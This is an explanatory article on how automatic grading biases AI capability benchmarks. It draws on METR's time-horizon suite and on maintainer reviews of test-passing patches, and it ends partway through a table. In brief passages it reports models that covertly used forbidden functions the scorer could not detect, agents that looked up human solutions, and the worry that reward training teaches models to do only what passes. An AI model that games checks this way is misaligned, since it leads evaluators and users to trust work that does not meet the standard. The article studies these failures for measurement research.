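# Bias from automatic grading in measurements of AI capability

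## What automatic grading measures and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do and to compare systems. Most benchmarks for language models use automatic scoring, in which a program checks each attempt by a fixed rule, such as a set of tests or a stored answer, and nobody judges the work itself. Developers publish the share of attempts that pass, and forecasters extrapolate from these scores.

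Readers of such a figure usually want to know how often the system would produce acceptable work on a real job, which is slightly different from what the figure measures. A scoring program may accept work that a competent person would send back, or reject work that the same person would use. Gradable tasks, meaning those for which somebody can write a reliable scoring program at acceptable cost, may also differ from other tasks. Bias from automatic grading is the error that these differences introduce into estimates of capability. Most of the worry concerns overestimates, but underestimates are also possible, and the size of the error may vary a good deal between kinds of work.

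### Why evaluators rely on programs

Automatic grading is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Research Update* (August 2025), from METR, a non-profit institute that measures the capabilities of AI systems, notes that an evaluator can reuse the same tests on every new system, that the tests run quickly, and that no person has to read the output. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, also from METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran each model about eight times on each task, and 104 of their tasks take a skilled person roughly a minute or longer. That makes about 830 attempts per model on these tasks. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each attempt would need more than 200 hours, or five working weeks, and would have to start again for each new model.

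Another advantage of automatic grading is that it is repeatable. Examiners have known for over a century that competent readers give the same essay different marks, and that one reader may mark it differently on another day. A program that applies a fixed rule does not vary in this way, so a difference between two models' scores cannot come from a change of grader. But a cheap, fast and perfectly repeatable check can still measure the wrong thing.

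### Kinds of check

Kwa and colleagues assembled a suite of 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that includes most of the common kinds of automatic grading. The simplest is multiple choice. In one question, the model has to choose which of four files most likely holds a password, based on a list of their names. Exact-answer grading is similar, but the program compares the model's response with a stored answer, such as a single missing word of code or the result of a sum.

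Automatic graders usually check longer programming work with unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, uses tests that the original human programmers wrote for their own repairs. Other tasks are scored on a measured quantity. For example, the grading program might time a script that the model had to make faster, or compute the loss of a small network that the model had to train to predict text. The loss is a number that falls as the predictions improve.

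Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a measured quantity into a pass or a fail. For seven research tasks that allow eight hours each, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of human experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. A "pass" on these tasks means that the model did at least as well as a typical expert on that one score, not that it passed every test in a set.

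All of these checks miss something. A correct choice among four options does not show that the model could have found the answer without the options. Unit tests cover the behaviours their author thought of, and METR gives documentation as an example of a quality that is hard to write a test for. Timing can also miss a broken rule. One of the research tasks forbids certain programming functions, and Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes used them indirectly, in a way the scoring program could not detect, though the researchers judged the effect on their results to be small.

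Another of the research tasks is to build a small chatbot, which is scored by how often a separate language model, Llama-3 8B, prefers its answers to those of two rivals. A language model used to grade work, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric, is an LLM judge. An LLM judge is similar to an automatic score in cost and speed, but it can also consider clarity or the quality of an explanation. That makes it closer to holistic review, in which a competent person judges whether the work would be accepted in use as it stands. It differs from both because it follows no fixed rule that anyone can inspect, and no competent person has agreed to use the work. Its verdict is better treated as a prediction of what a reviewer would decide, and people need to review a sample of the same work to find out how accurate that prediction is.

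Holistic review also needs a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable work. Kwa and colleagues describe how METR's engineers graded proposed changes to one of their own code repositories. They gave 0 to a change that needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 to one that needed minor corrections before anyone could merge it (add it to the project's official code), 0.75 to one with trivial blemishes, and 1 to one they could merge as it was. The cut-off falls between 0.25 and 0.75, and an average of the grades would hide how many changes fell on each side of it.

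### Three rates and two gaps

Let *a* be the automatic pass rate on a set of gradable tasks. Let *h* be the rate at which competent reviewers would accept the same work from the same attempts. Let *r* be the acceptance rate, under the same kind of review, on the target work: the body of real tasks about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. Then

a − r = (a − h) + (h − r)

The term a − h is the grading gap, and h − r is the selection gap. Although h cancels when the two are added, including it means that each term changes only one thing. The grading gap compares two verdicts on the same work, and the selection gap compares one kind of verdict on two sets of tasks.

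In a hypothetical example, a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files on its own) passes the tests on 60% of a benchmark's tasks. Experienced programmers who read the same submissions would accept 35% of them. On a random sample of jobs from a company's backlog, they would accept 20% of the agent's work. The benchmark therefore overstates the agent's usefulness on the backlog by 40 points. The grading gap accounts for 25 of those points and the selection gap for 15.

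An evaluator who knew only the 60% and the 20% could not tell how much of the 40-point difference came from the tests and how much from the choice of benchmark tasks, and the remedy depends on that split. If the reviewers had accepted 55% of the benchmark submissions, the tests would account for 5 points and the choice of tasks for 35. Stricter tests would then help little, because the existing ones would be nearly sound. If the reviewers had accepted 25%, the split would be reversed, and the tests would need fixing.

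A false pass is unacceptable work that the check accepts, and a false fail is acceptable work that it rejects. The grading gap is the share of all attempts that are false passes minus the share that are false fails. In the invented case, of every 100 submissions, the reviewers might have rejected 27 of the 60 that passed the check and accepted 2 of the 40 that failed. That would make 33 + 2 = 35 submissions acceptable and the gap 27 − 2 = 25 points. A grading gap of zero does not show that a check is sound, because ten false passes and ten false fails in every hundred attempts also produce zero. A model with a different style of work might get a quite different mix of these errors from the same check.

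Either gap can be negative. Tests that accept only one of several valid solutions can push *a* below *h*. The selection gap is negative when benchmark builders deliberately choose hard tasks, as they often do. Kwa and colleagues point out that two well-known question sets, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were filtered to keep only questions that the best models at the time got wrong. A low score on such a set may understate how well the same model does on ordinary questions.

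The split also assumes that all reviewers apply the same standard. METR observes that large, mature software projects require documentation and test coverage that many other projects don't. If *h* comes from the maintainers of such a project and *r* from the owner of a small internal tool, then part of *h* − *r* is due to differences between the reviewers rather than the tasks.

### Easier for models, compared with people

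The selection gap can reflect task length rather than gradability. Suppose that the gradable tasks take a skilled person fifteen minutes and the target tasks take four hours. The model will almost certainly do worse on the target tasks, but so would most people, so the drop would not be evidence that gradability helps models in particular. The interesting claim is that gradable tasks are easier for models *relative to people*, meaning that among tasks that demand equal human effort, models do better on those that a program can score.

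To test that claim an evaluator needs a way to hold human effort constant, and Kwa and colleagues supply one. They time skilled people on each task and then ask how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The formula is

success = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

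where *t* is the task's human time, *H* is the model's 50% horizon, β is the steepness of the decline, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For *t* Kwa and colleagues use the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. They then fit *H* and β for each model from its record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *H* the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, which is why *H* is the 50% point. With the logarithm in base 2, each doubling of task length moves the bracket by one unit. On their tasks the fitted horizon ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model of 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 of 2025.

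To take an invented example, the formula predicts that a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 will succeed on 77% of fifteen-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. This β is realistic. It puts the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time at about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If the gradable tasks took fifteen minutes and the target tasks four hours, a model that was equally good at both, relative to people, would still show a drop of 54 percentage points because of length alone.

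The remedy is to compare tasks of similar length, or to fit a separate horizon to each set of tasks under the same kind of review. If reviewers' verdicts gave this model a horizon of 60 minutes on gradable tasks and 15 minutes on the target work, with the same β, then its acceptance rates on one-hour tasks would be 50% and 23%, a 27-point difference that task length cannot explain. The published horizons are not enough for this comparison because they count automatic passes as successes. Any grading gap on the underlying tasks is already included in *H*, and if reviewers rejected much of the work that had passed, the whole curve would fall and *H* would shrink.

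How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave a handful of issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would have predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times would have. This matters less for a comparison of two sets of tasks if the same sort of person times both, because multiplying every *t* by a constant multiplies the fitted *H* by the same constant and leaves the predicted success rates unchanged. But if newcomers time the gradable tasks and insiders time the target work, the model would look several times worse at the target work because different people supplied the times.

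In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the data on human times are too poor to support any conclusion. He estimates that there were about three successful attempts per task. He also objects that METR recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR offered bonuses for speed and success, but he thinks they were too uncertain to matter much. Kwa and colleagues describe biases in the opposite direction. They discarded failed attempts, which makes the remaining times too short, and they say the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up. Nobody has measured how far these effects offset each other.

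A constant error would do limited harm to forecasts. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would lag the published one by about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or just under two years at the 207 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues fitted to 2019–2025. Witkin's better point is that the inflation may not be constant. Specialists might save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the slope wrong as well as the level. He gives reasons to expect this but does not measure it.

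### Why gradable tasks might favour models

Discussions of the bias often cite four causes. First, the check may be incomplete, so a model can pass with work that lacks something a reviewer would require. Second, tasks that can be graded automatically tend to be clearly specified, because writing a check requires first deciding what a correct result looks like. Third, developers train models on checkable tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when its work passes an automatic check. Fourth, when a program can score a task, the model can often check its own work along the way by running its code, reading the error message and trying again.

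An incomplete check widens only the grading gap. Tidy specification and self-checking widen the selection gap. They make the work better, as a reviewer would agree, but the improvement does not carry over to tasks without those features. People also benefit from clear instructions and quick feedback, so among tasks that take people the same time, these two causes matter only to the extent that they help models more than they help people. RLVR could widen both gaps. Practice may give a model real skill on gradable tasks that it lacks on others, and rewarding work for passing, regardless of its quality in other respects, may also teach the model to do only what is needed to pass.

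The evidence for each separate cause is weaker than the evidence that scores and usefulness diverge. Kwa and colleagues say that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take and so tends to remove open-endedness and the need for value judgements, which is an observation about how such tasks are built. METR says one might expect the effect of RLVR, but has not tested it. It also warns that the software issues in its study, which it chose because they came with many good tests, may have been more clearly scoped than ordinary ones. The causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were filtered to be both automatically checkable and well specified, so comparing that benchmark with everyday programming cannot show which of the two properties made the difference.

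The idea that convenient scoring shapes what gets learned is older than language models. In *The Real Test Bias*, a report for the Educational Testing Service, an American maker of standardised examinations, Norman Frederiksen (1981) argued that schools respond to pressure for results by raising their scores on whatever tests the authorities use. These were usually multiple-choice tests, which cost so much less to score that they had "virtually driven out" tests in which pupils construct their own answers. Teaching then shifts towards what the multiple-choice tests measure and away from what they omit. By "bias", Frederiksen mainly meant this distortion of the curriculum rather than errors in pupils' marks. He brought the argument to a wider audience in *American Psychologist*, under the same title (Frederiksen, 1984).

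He read the studies as showing that the format made little difference to tests of basic skills but a real difference to tests of complex problem solving. He also thought that conventional formats favoured crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and practised skill) over fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). Education researchers still disagree about whether the format matters for complex skills, and some hold that well-designed multiple-choice questions test them about as well as written answers do.

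As in education, ease of scoring determines which tasks fill AI benchmarks and, under RLVR, which tasks the models practise on. The parallel is imperfect, because a teacher can choose to teach what the examination leaves out, whereas in RLVR the check supplies the reward directly. Frederiksen suggested justifying the cost of the more expensive tests by also using them in lessons, for practice and feedback. METR similarly suggests that if LLM judges can provide a useful training signal on messy or subjective tasks, the shortfall on work that no program can score is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

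## Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Software is a convenient place to measure the grading gap because programmers already do holistic review routinely. To change an open-source project, a programmer submits a pull request, which contains the changed code (the patch) and a description of it. The project's maintainers, who look after the official code, read the pull request and either merge it or ask for changes. An evaluator can therefore run tests on a patch, show the same patch to a maintainer, and compare the test results with the maintainer's decision.

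### Eighteen issues from two projects

The first measurement of this kind for AI agents came from METR in August 2025. The researchers wanted to explain the surprising result of an earlier trial of developers' productivity, so they took 18 issues (requests for a repair or a new feature) from that trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR kept only issues for which the original programmer had written unit tests, and worked up from the shortest.

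Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, attempted each issue as a coding agent in a working copy of the project from before the human repair. The agent never saw the tests. It had internet access, and in several runs it found the human solution on GitHub, which hosts both projects. METR excluded those runs.

The agent's code passed all of the human author's tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 points). METR then picked one run per task at random, and its staff reviewed the submissions for 15 of the tasks. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of the 15 could be merged as it stood. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring a submission up to standard. For those that had passed, the estimate was 26 minutes, a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough because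 the reviewers made them by comparing each submission with a human version they had not written.

The right pass rate for calculating the grading gap is 27%, the rate among the 15 reviewed submissions, rather than 38%. None were accepted, so the gap is 27 points. The sample is tiny, though, because only four of the reviewed submissions passed the tests. If half of all test-passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would still be a one in 16 chance of all four being rejected.

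The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and a submission could have several. METR reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 (100%) | 1 (25%) |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 10 (91%) | 4 (100%) |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 (89%) | 3 (75%) |
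| Formatting, linting (automatic style checks) or data types | 8 (73%) | 3 (75%) |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 (64%) | 2 (50%) |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation, which is why that row has 9 submissions instead of 11.

The tests seem to have detected functional defects well. In the first row, every submission that failed the tests had a real functional defect, and only one of the four that passed had one. The other rows look much the same in both columns. On these few submissions, at least, passing the tests was almost no indication of whether the documentation or formatting was in order.

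All 15 submissions had at least three of the five problems, and nine had at least four. Fixing only one kind of problem, for example by reminding the agent to write documentation, would therefore not have made any submission mergeable. The agent's instructions did not mention documentation, but they did tell it to run the project's linting steps, and 11 submissions still had problems with formatting, linting or types.

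### What the tests could not detect

One of the stdlib-js tasks, "slice-grapheme-clusters", is an example of a false pass. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as one character, although a computer may store it as several. The emoji of a family of four, for example, is stored as four person emoji joined by invisible characters. JavaScript's built-in function for extracting part of a string counts storage units, so it can split such an emoji. The function requested in the issue takes a string, a start position and an end position, and counts positions in whole visible characters.

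The human author had written 26 test cases, covering plain words, Chinese and Hindi text, emoji with different skin tones, empty strings, positions counted backwards from the end of the string, and end positions beyond it. In one test, the function receives emoji of a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and has to return the pizza. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human's.

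The human version calls an existing library function to count the clusters, then goes through the string and collects the ones in range. The agent overlooked that function and wrote its own helper, which lists every boundary between clusters. It also added type checks that METR considered redundant, and a branch for a count of zero that can never run because the code calculates the count as the number of boundaries plus one. None of this affects what the function returns for valid input, so tests that compare outputs would not detect it. A maintainer still has reason to object, because the project would now contain two pieces of code for counting clusters and somebody would have to keep both correct. METR also marked the submission down for its tests, documentation and formatting, and estimated that the repair would take 15 minutes.

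In other cases the tests do not check behaviour that does matter to users. Another stdlib-js issue was a request for a function that applies a given operation to each element of an array. The agent's version returned the array afterwards, and the human version returned nothing. Neither the issue nor the tests specified which was correct, and METR's reviewer was unsure.

### Maintainers review patches from SWE-bench

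In the August study, METR's own staff reviewed the code, and they knew a model had written it. METR fixed both weaknesses in a larger study published in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PR" stands for pull request, and "main" is the official version of the code). Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush wrote the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

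Four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified took part in the study: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI had already run five models on the benchmark, and the maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches as a control.

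The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. METR removed stray debugging files first, because nobody had told the agents to clean up. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore whether a patch included new tests. This instruction favoured the models, because inadequate tests were the most common fault in the August study. Each maintainer saw several attempts at the same issue over time, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

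METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 issues and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid repair. If the same share of all failing patches (3.7%) were acceptable, the gap would shrink by less than two points. One case in 27 is weak evidence, and the patches were not a random sample. But even if the true rate were 19%, about the highest compatible with one in 27, the gap would shrink by only 8 points. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for tests that reject valid repairs, which probably kept the rate low.

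### The gap, and what dividing by 68% assumes

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), even though their own projects had merged all of them. METR treats 68% as the score that fully acceptable work would get from these reviewers, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic scores are not adjusted, because all the human patches pass the tests.

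After this adjustment, the automatic score exceeds the maintainers' acceptance rate by an average of 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7). Without it, the difference is 34.9 points (standard error 2.2). These figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment, which divides by 0.68.

The maintainers accepted just under 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after adjusting for noise. METR's summary rounds the adjusted rejection rate of 42% up to roughly half. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, uses the raw rates and reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of these patches, depending on the model.

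Whether to prefer 24 points or 35 depends on why the maintainers rejected 15 patches that their own projects had once merged. Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if reviewers turn away 32% of good patches at random and never let a bad one through. But a reviewer who is erratic enough to reject good work may also accept bad work. Let *p* be the share of test-passing patches that deserve to be merged, and *f* the chance that a reviewer accepts one that doesn't. Then

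observed acceptance = 0.68*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If *f* is zero, the observed 40% gives a *p* of 58%, which is METR's adjusted figure. If *f* is 10%, *p* falls to 51%. If *f* is 20%, *p* falls to 41% and the gap is 34 points, almost the same as with no adjustment. METR did not measure *f*. Having two maintainers review the same patch would have given some idea of it, but scikit-learn's two maintainers divided the patches between them.

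The rejections may also reflect higher standards rather than noise, since the issues are old and a project's standards can rise over the years. If the maintainers were applying today's standards consistently, the raw acceptance rate already measures what they would merge today. METR argues for noise on the grounds that the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there, so most of their objections must have been small. But small objections could come equally from personal taste or a stricter house style.

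The control is also small. Maintainers accepted 32 of its 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Dividing by those values instead of the observed 68% gives gaps of about 15 and 29 points. METR says its error bars leave out this uncertainty. The gap remains across this range, and would disappear only if these maintainers rejected 60% of good patches.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

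The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not really solve the issue, some broke other code, and others were of too low quality (such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions). The Decoder reports that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The tests were meant to catch such errors, so not all of the gap is about style.

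The kinds of fault differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults in the patches that passed. Claude Opus 4 had fewer test failures than 3.7 Sonnet, and more patches whose only fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

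METR also converted both kinds of verdict into time horizons, using the time estimates that come with the benchmark:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

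For Sonnet 4.5, the tests give a horizon about six times as long as the maintainers' verdicts do. This ratio and the gap of 24 or 35 points express the same finding in different units. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the success rate greatly shortens the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. With a β of 0.6, a fall from 58% to 23% at a fixed task length divides the horizon by nearly six. METR warns that these horizons are less reliable than usual, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data.

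GPT-5 is the exception, ranking second by the tests but tying with the oldest model by the maintainers' verdicts. One model's noisy estimates are not enough to show that a benchmark ranks models wrongly, but they are a reason not to assume that a grading gap measured on one developer's models applies to another's.

Some of the maintainers' objections could become tests. The benchmark *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns constraints from maintainers' real reviews into executable checks, separate from the functional ones. In one example, a functional test checks whether a program now leaves some extra fields out of its output, and a compatibility test checks whether code written for the old output format still works. A patch can pass the first and fail the second. The grading gap therefore depends partly on how much effort the benchmark's builders put into the tests.

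### Is the gap growing?

In METR's data, the gap grew by 9.6 percentage points a year after the adjustment (standard error 5.5) and by 15.5 points a year before it (standard error 4.6). The adjusted figure is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. If the gap is growing, a forecaster can't correct for it by subtracting a constant.

The estimated growth of the gap depends heavily on which data are included. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, which removes GPT-5, the growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too large for the estimate to be informative. The gap grew by 21.4 points a year on Sphinx and 23.7 on pytest, but shrank by 12.1 on scikit-learn (standard error 10.0). Its average size ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, and was clearly positive on all three projects. Sphinx and pytest had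 only one maintainer each, so differences between projects can't be separated from differences between maintainers. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak.

Even if the gap did widen, passing patches did not necessarily become less likely to be merged. The models' automatic scores were rising by about 28 points a year. If the maintainers had rejected a constant 42% of passing patches, the gap would have grown by 42% of that, or about 12 points a year. The measured growth was slightly less. For forecasting, a constant rejection rate may therefore be a better first assumption than a constant gap in points.

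Other readers looked only at the maintainers' verdicts. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* (circulated as "Are LLM merge rates not getting better?") compared three descriptions of the acceptance rates: a steady upward slope, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. The author left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the rest, and measured how badly it predicted the missing one. The average squared errors were 0.0129 for the slope, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change. He concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

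The data can't support that conclusion. The square-rooted errors are about 11 points for the sloped line and 10 for the flat line, which is hardly a difference with only five models. The method also puts a sloped line at a disadvantage, because leaving out the oldest or newest model forces the line to extrapolate. The flat stretch in the data lasts only seven months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Sonnet 4.5 in September. Commenters on *Are LLMs not getting better?* added that METR had mixed developers' flagship models with mid-range ones, and that many users had noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came too late for the study. The post is right, in its postscript, that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the newer models.

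### Models from 2026

METR's list of research updates, *Notes*, shows no repeat of the study with later models. The closest work is a new benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them refuse to merge a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and any other gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria. The grading combines tests, limits on which files a patch may change, and LLM judges for readability and style.

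Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at the launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores understate how often it met all the conditions for merging, because a mergeable solution with minor flaws gets less than full marks.

In one task, models had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch. METR described this kind of fault in August 2025, and a leading model was still producing it the next year.

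However, FrontierCode cannot show whether the grading gap has narrowed. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the same solutions would have passed ordinary tests, so there is no automatic score for comparison. The tasks are also deliberately hard, a program applies the maintainers' criteria for them, and Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark is changing quickly too. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision that gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, and notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

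### One attempt and no feedback

METR says that its results do not establish a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback from a reviewer. Human programmers usually get feedback, and the human patches in the control were the final versions after that process. The SWE-bench agents were not told to write proper tests, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the complaints about quality and house style. The agent in the August study had a basic set-up and instructions that had been refined for a few hours. A fairer comparison with people would give the agent the maintainers' comments and measure how long it takes to produce an acceptable patch. METR proposes this as future work.

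Agents' code is accepted much more often in everyday use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub and found that projects had merged 71% of them, whereas METR's maintainers accepted 23%. But in everyday use, people choose which jobs to give an agent, and they often correct the result before merging it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, who found that in 79% of such pull requests a single developer read the agent's code, made any corrections and merged it. Many of these developers are working on small projects of their own, and may accept code that the maintainers of scikit-learn would reject. The 71% is better read as the success rate of a person and an agent together, on work that the person thought suitable.

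A merge is an imperfect standard too. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later corrective fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Very little at the time of merging showed which ones would need fixing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that were supposed to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. When a patch came with its own tests, they usually passed on the old code as well, so they did not verify the speedup. Reviewers evidently approve some bad work, so *f* in the equation above is unlikely to be zero and METR's adjusted figure of 24 points is probably too low.

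How much this matters to a forecast depends on the rate of progress. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks capabilities double every three to six months, so even a two- to tenfold shortfall closes quickly. At that rate, a sixfold difference in time horizon amounts to a delay of about 8 to 16 months. This assumes that the time horizon measured by maintainers' verdicts grows as fast as the one measured by tests. METR tried to compare the two growth rates but found the result too noisy to use.

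### Both studies used only gradable tasks

The two studies estimate the grading gap, *a* − *h*. They provide little evidence about the selection gap, *h* − *r*, because every task in them came with tests. METR checked that its 95 tasks are representative of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' pass rates on the two sets closely match. But SWE-bench Verified is itself a selection of checkable and clearly described repairs.

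The tasks were much larger in the August study, where the human patches changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. Both studies tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reviewers accepted some of its work on the small tasks and none on the large ones. The reviewers, projects and requirements also differed, and METR says the results are not strictly comparable, so this gap does not by itself show that acceptance falls on more realistic work.

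To measure the selection gap, the same maintainers would have to review an agent's work on issues that nobody had written tests for and that were similar in length to the issues with tests. Neither study included such issues. An agent might do worse on them because they tend to be vaguer, or about as well if whether an issue has tests depends mostly on how conscientious the original programmer was.

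## METR's time-horizon tasks and how they differ from ordinary work

METR's published time horizons also come entirely from tasks scored by a program, so those tasks cannot measure the whole selection gap either. But Kwa and colleagues recorded how each longer task differs from everyday work, and checked whether models did worse on the tasks that are more like everyday work.

### Building the suite

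The 170 tasks come from three collections. HCAST supplies 97 tasks, which take a skilled person between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplies seven eight-hour research tasks. The other 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure early models that could do almost nothing longer.

An HCAST task consists of instructions (usually no longer than a few paragraphs), starting files such as code or data, and a scoring program that returns a number between 0 and 1. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion from examples.

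Every HCAST task requires only typing commands and editing text in a shell. Most need no vision, because models were relatively better with text, and this choice favours the models. But METR's staff wrote all the very short tasks before seeing how any model did on them, and they did not try to make the HCAST tasks as hard as possible.

All the tasks also require little context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the instructions nor known to most outside experts. One example is a maintainer's memory of similar bugs in the same program. METR's tasks need less context than the average task in the middle of a larger project because each is self-contained.

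### What a scoring program rules out

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. The first is that their tasks are scored automatically. The others are that no task involves other autonomous agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

Automatic scoring restricts what a task can require, because a scoring program can only apply rules fixed in advance. The instructions have to specify a submission format that the program can read, such as a file with a certain name. The task's author must also decide beforehand what counts as success, which rules out tasks where choosing the goal is part of the job. Where two good qualities conflict, such as speed and readability, the author has to drop one or give each a fixed weight, and once the instructions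 disclose the weights, the worker has little left to judge. In the data-conversion task, a program can compare the script's output with the correct output, but a colleague who had asked for the script might also care whether it will handle a damaged file next month.

The other four differences do not follow from automatic scoring. A program can easily score a game of chess, even though chess has an opponent and one blunder can lose the game. METR avoided unforgiving tasks partly to save money on human attempts. Only successful attempts yield a usable time, so when an expert ruins a task in the sixth hour, METR has paid for most of a day's work and has no measurement. Tasks that need little context are also more practical, because outside contractors have to be able to do them. Some of the gap between the suite and ordinary work therefore comes from the need to time people, and a benchmark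 builder with more money could narrow it and still use automatic scoring.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

The time a task takes people only partly predicts whether a model can do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

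Kwa and colleagues suspected that part of the answer was messiness. Two contractors and a researcher marked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for the presence or absence of 16 properties, and the number present is the task's messiness score. The properties fall roughly into these groups:

| Concern | Properties |
|---|---|
| Goal and scoring | Scoring not purely automatic; scoring not fully explained; unstated requirements for a useful result; no supplied way to check an answer |
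| Mistakes and resources | A limited resource; a likely mistake that nobody can undo; no easy way to restart |
| Surroundings | An environment that changes by itself; effects that are hard to trace to their causes; an opponent that exploits weaknesses; coordination in real time |
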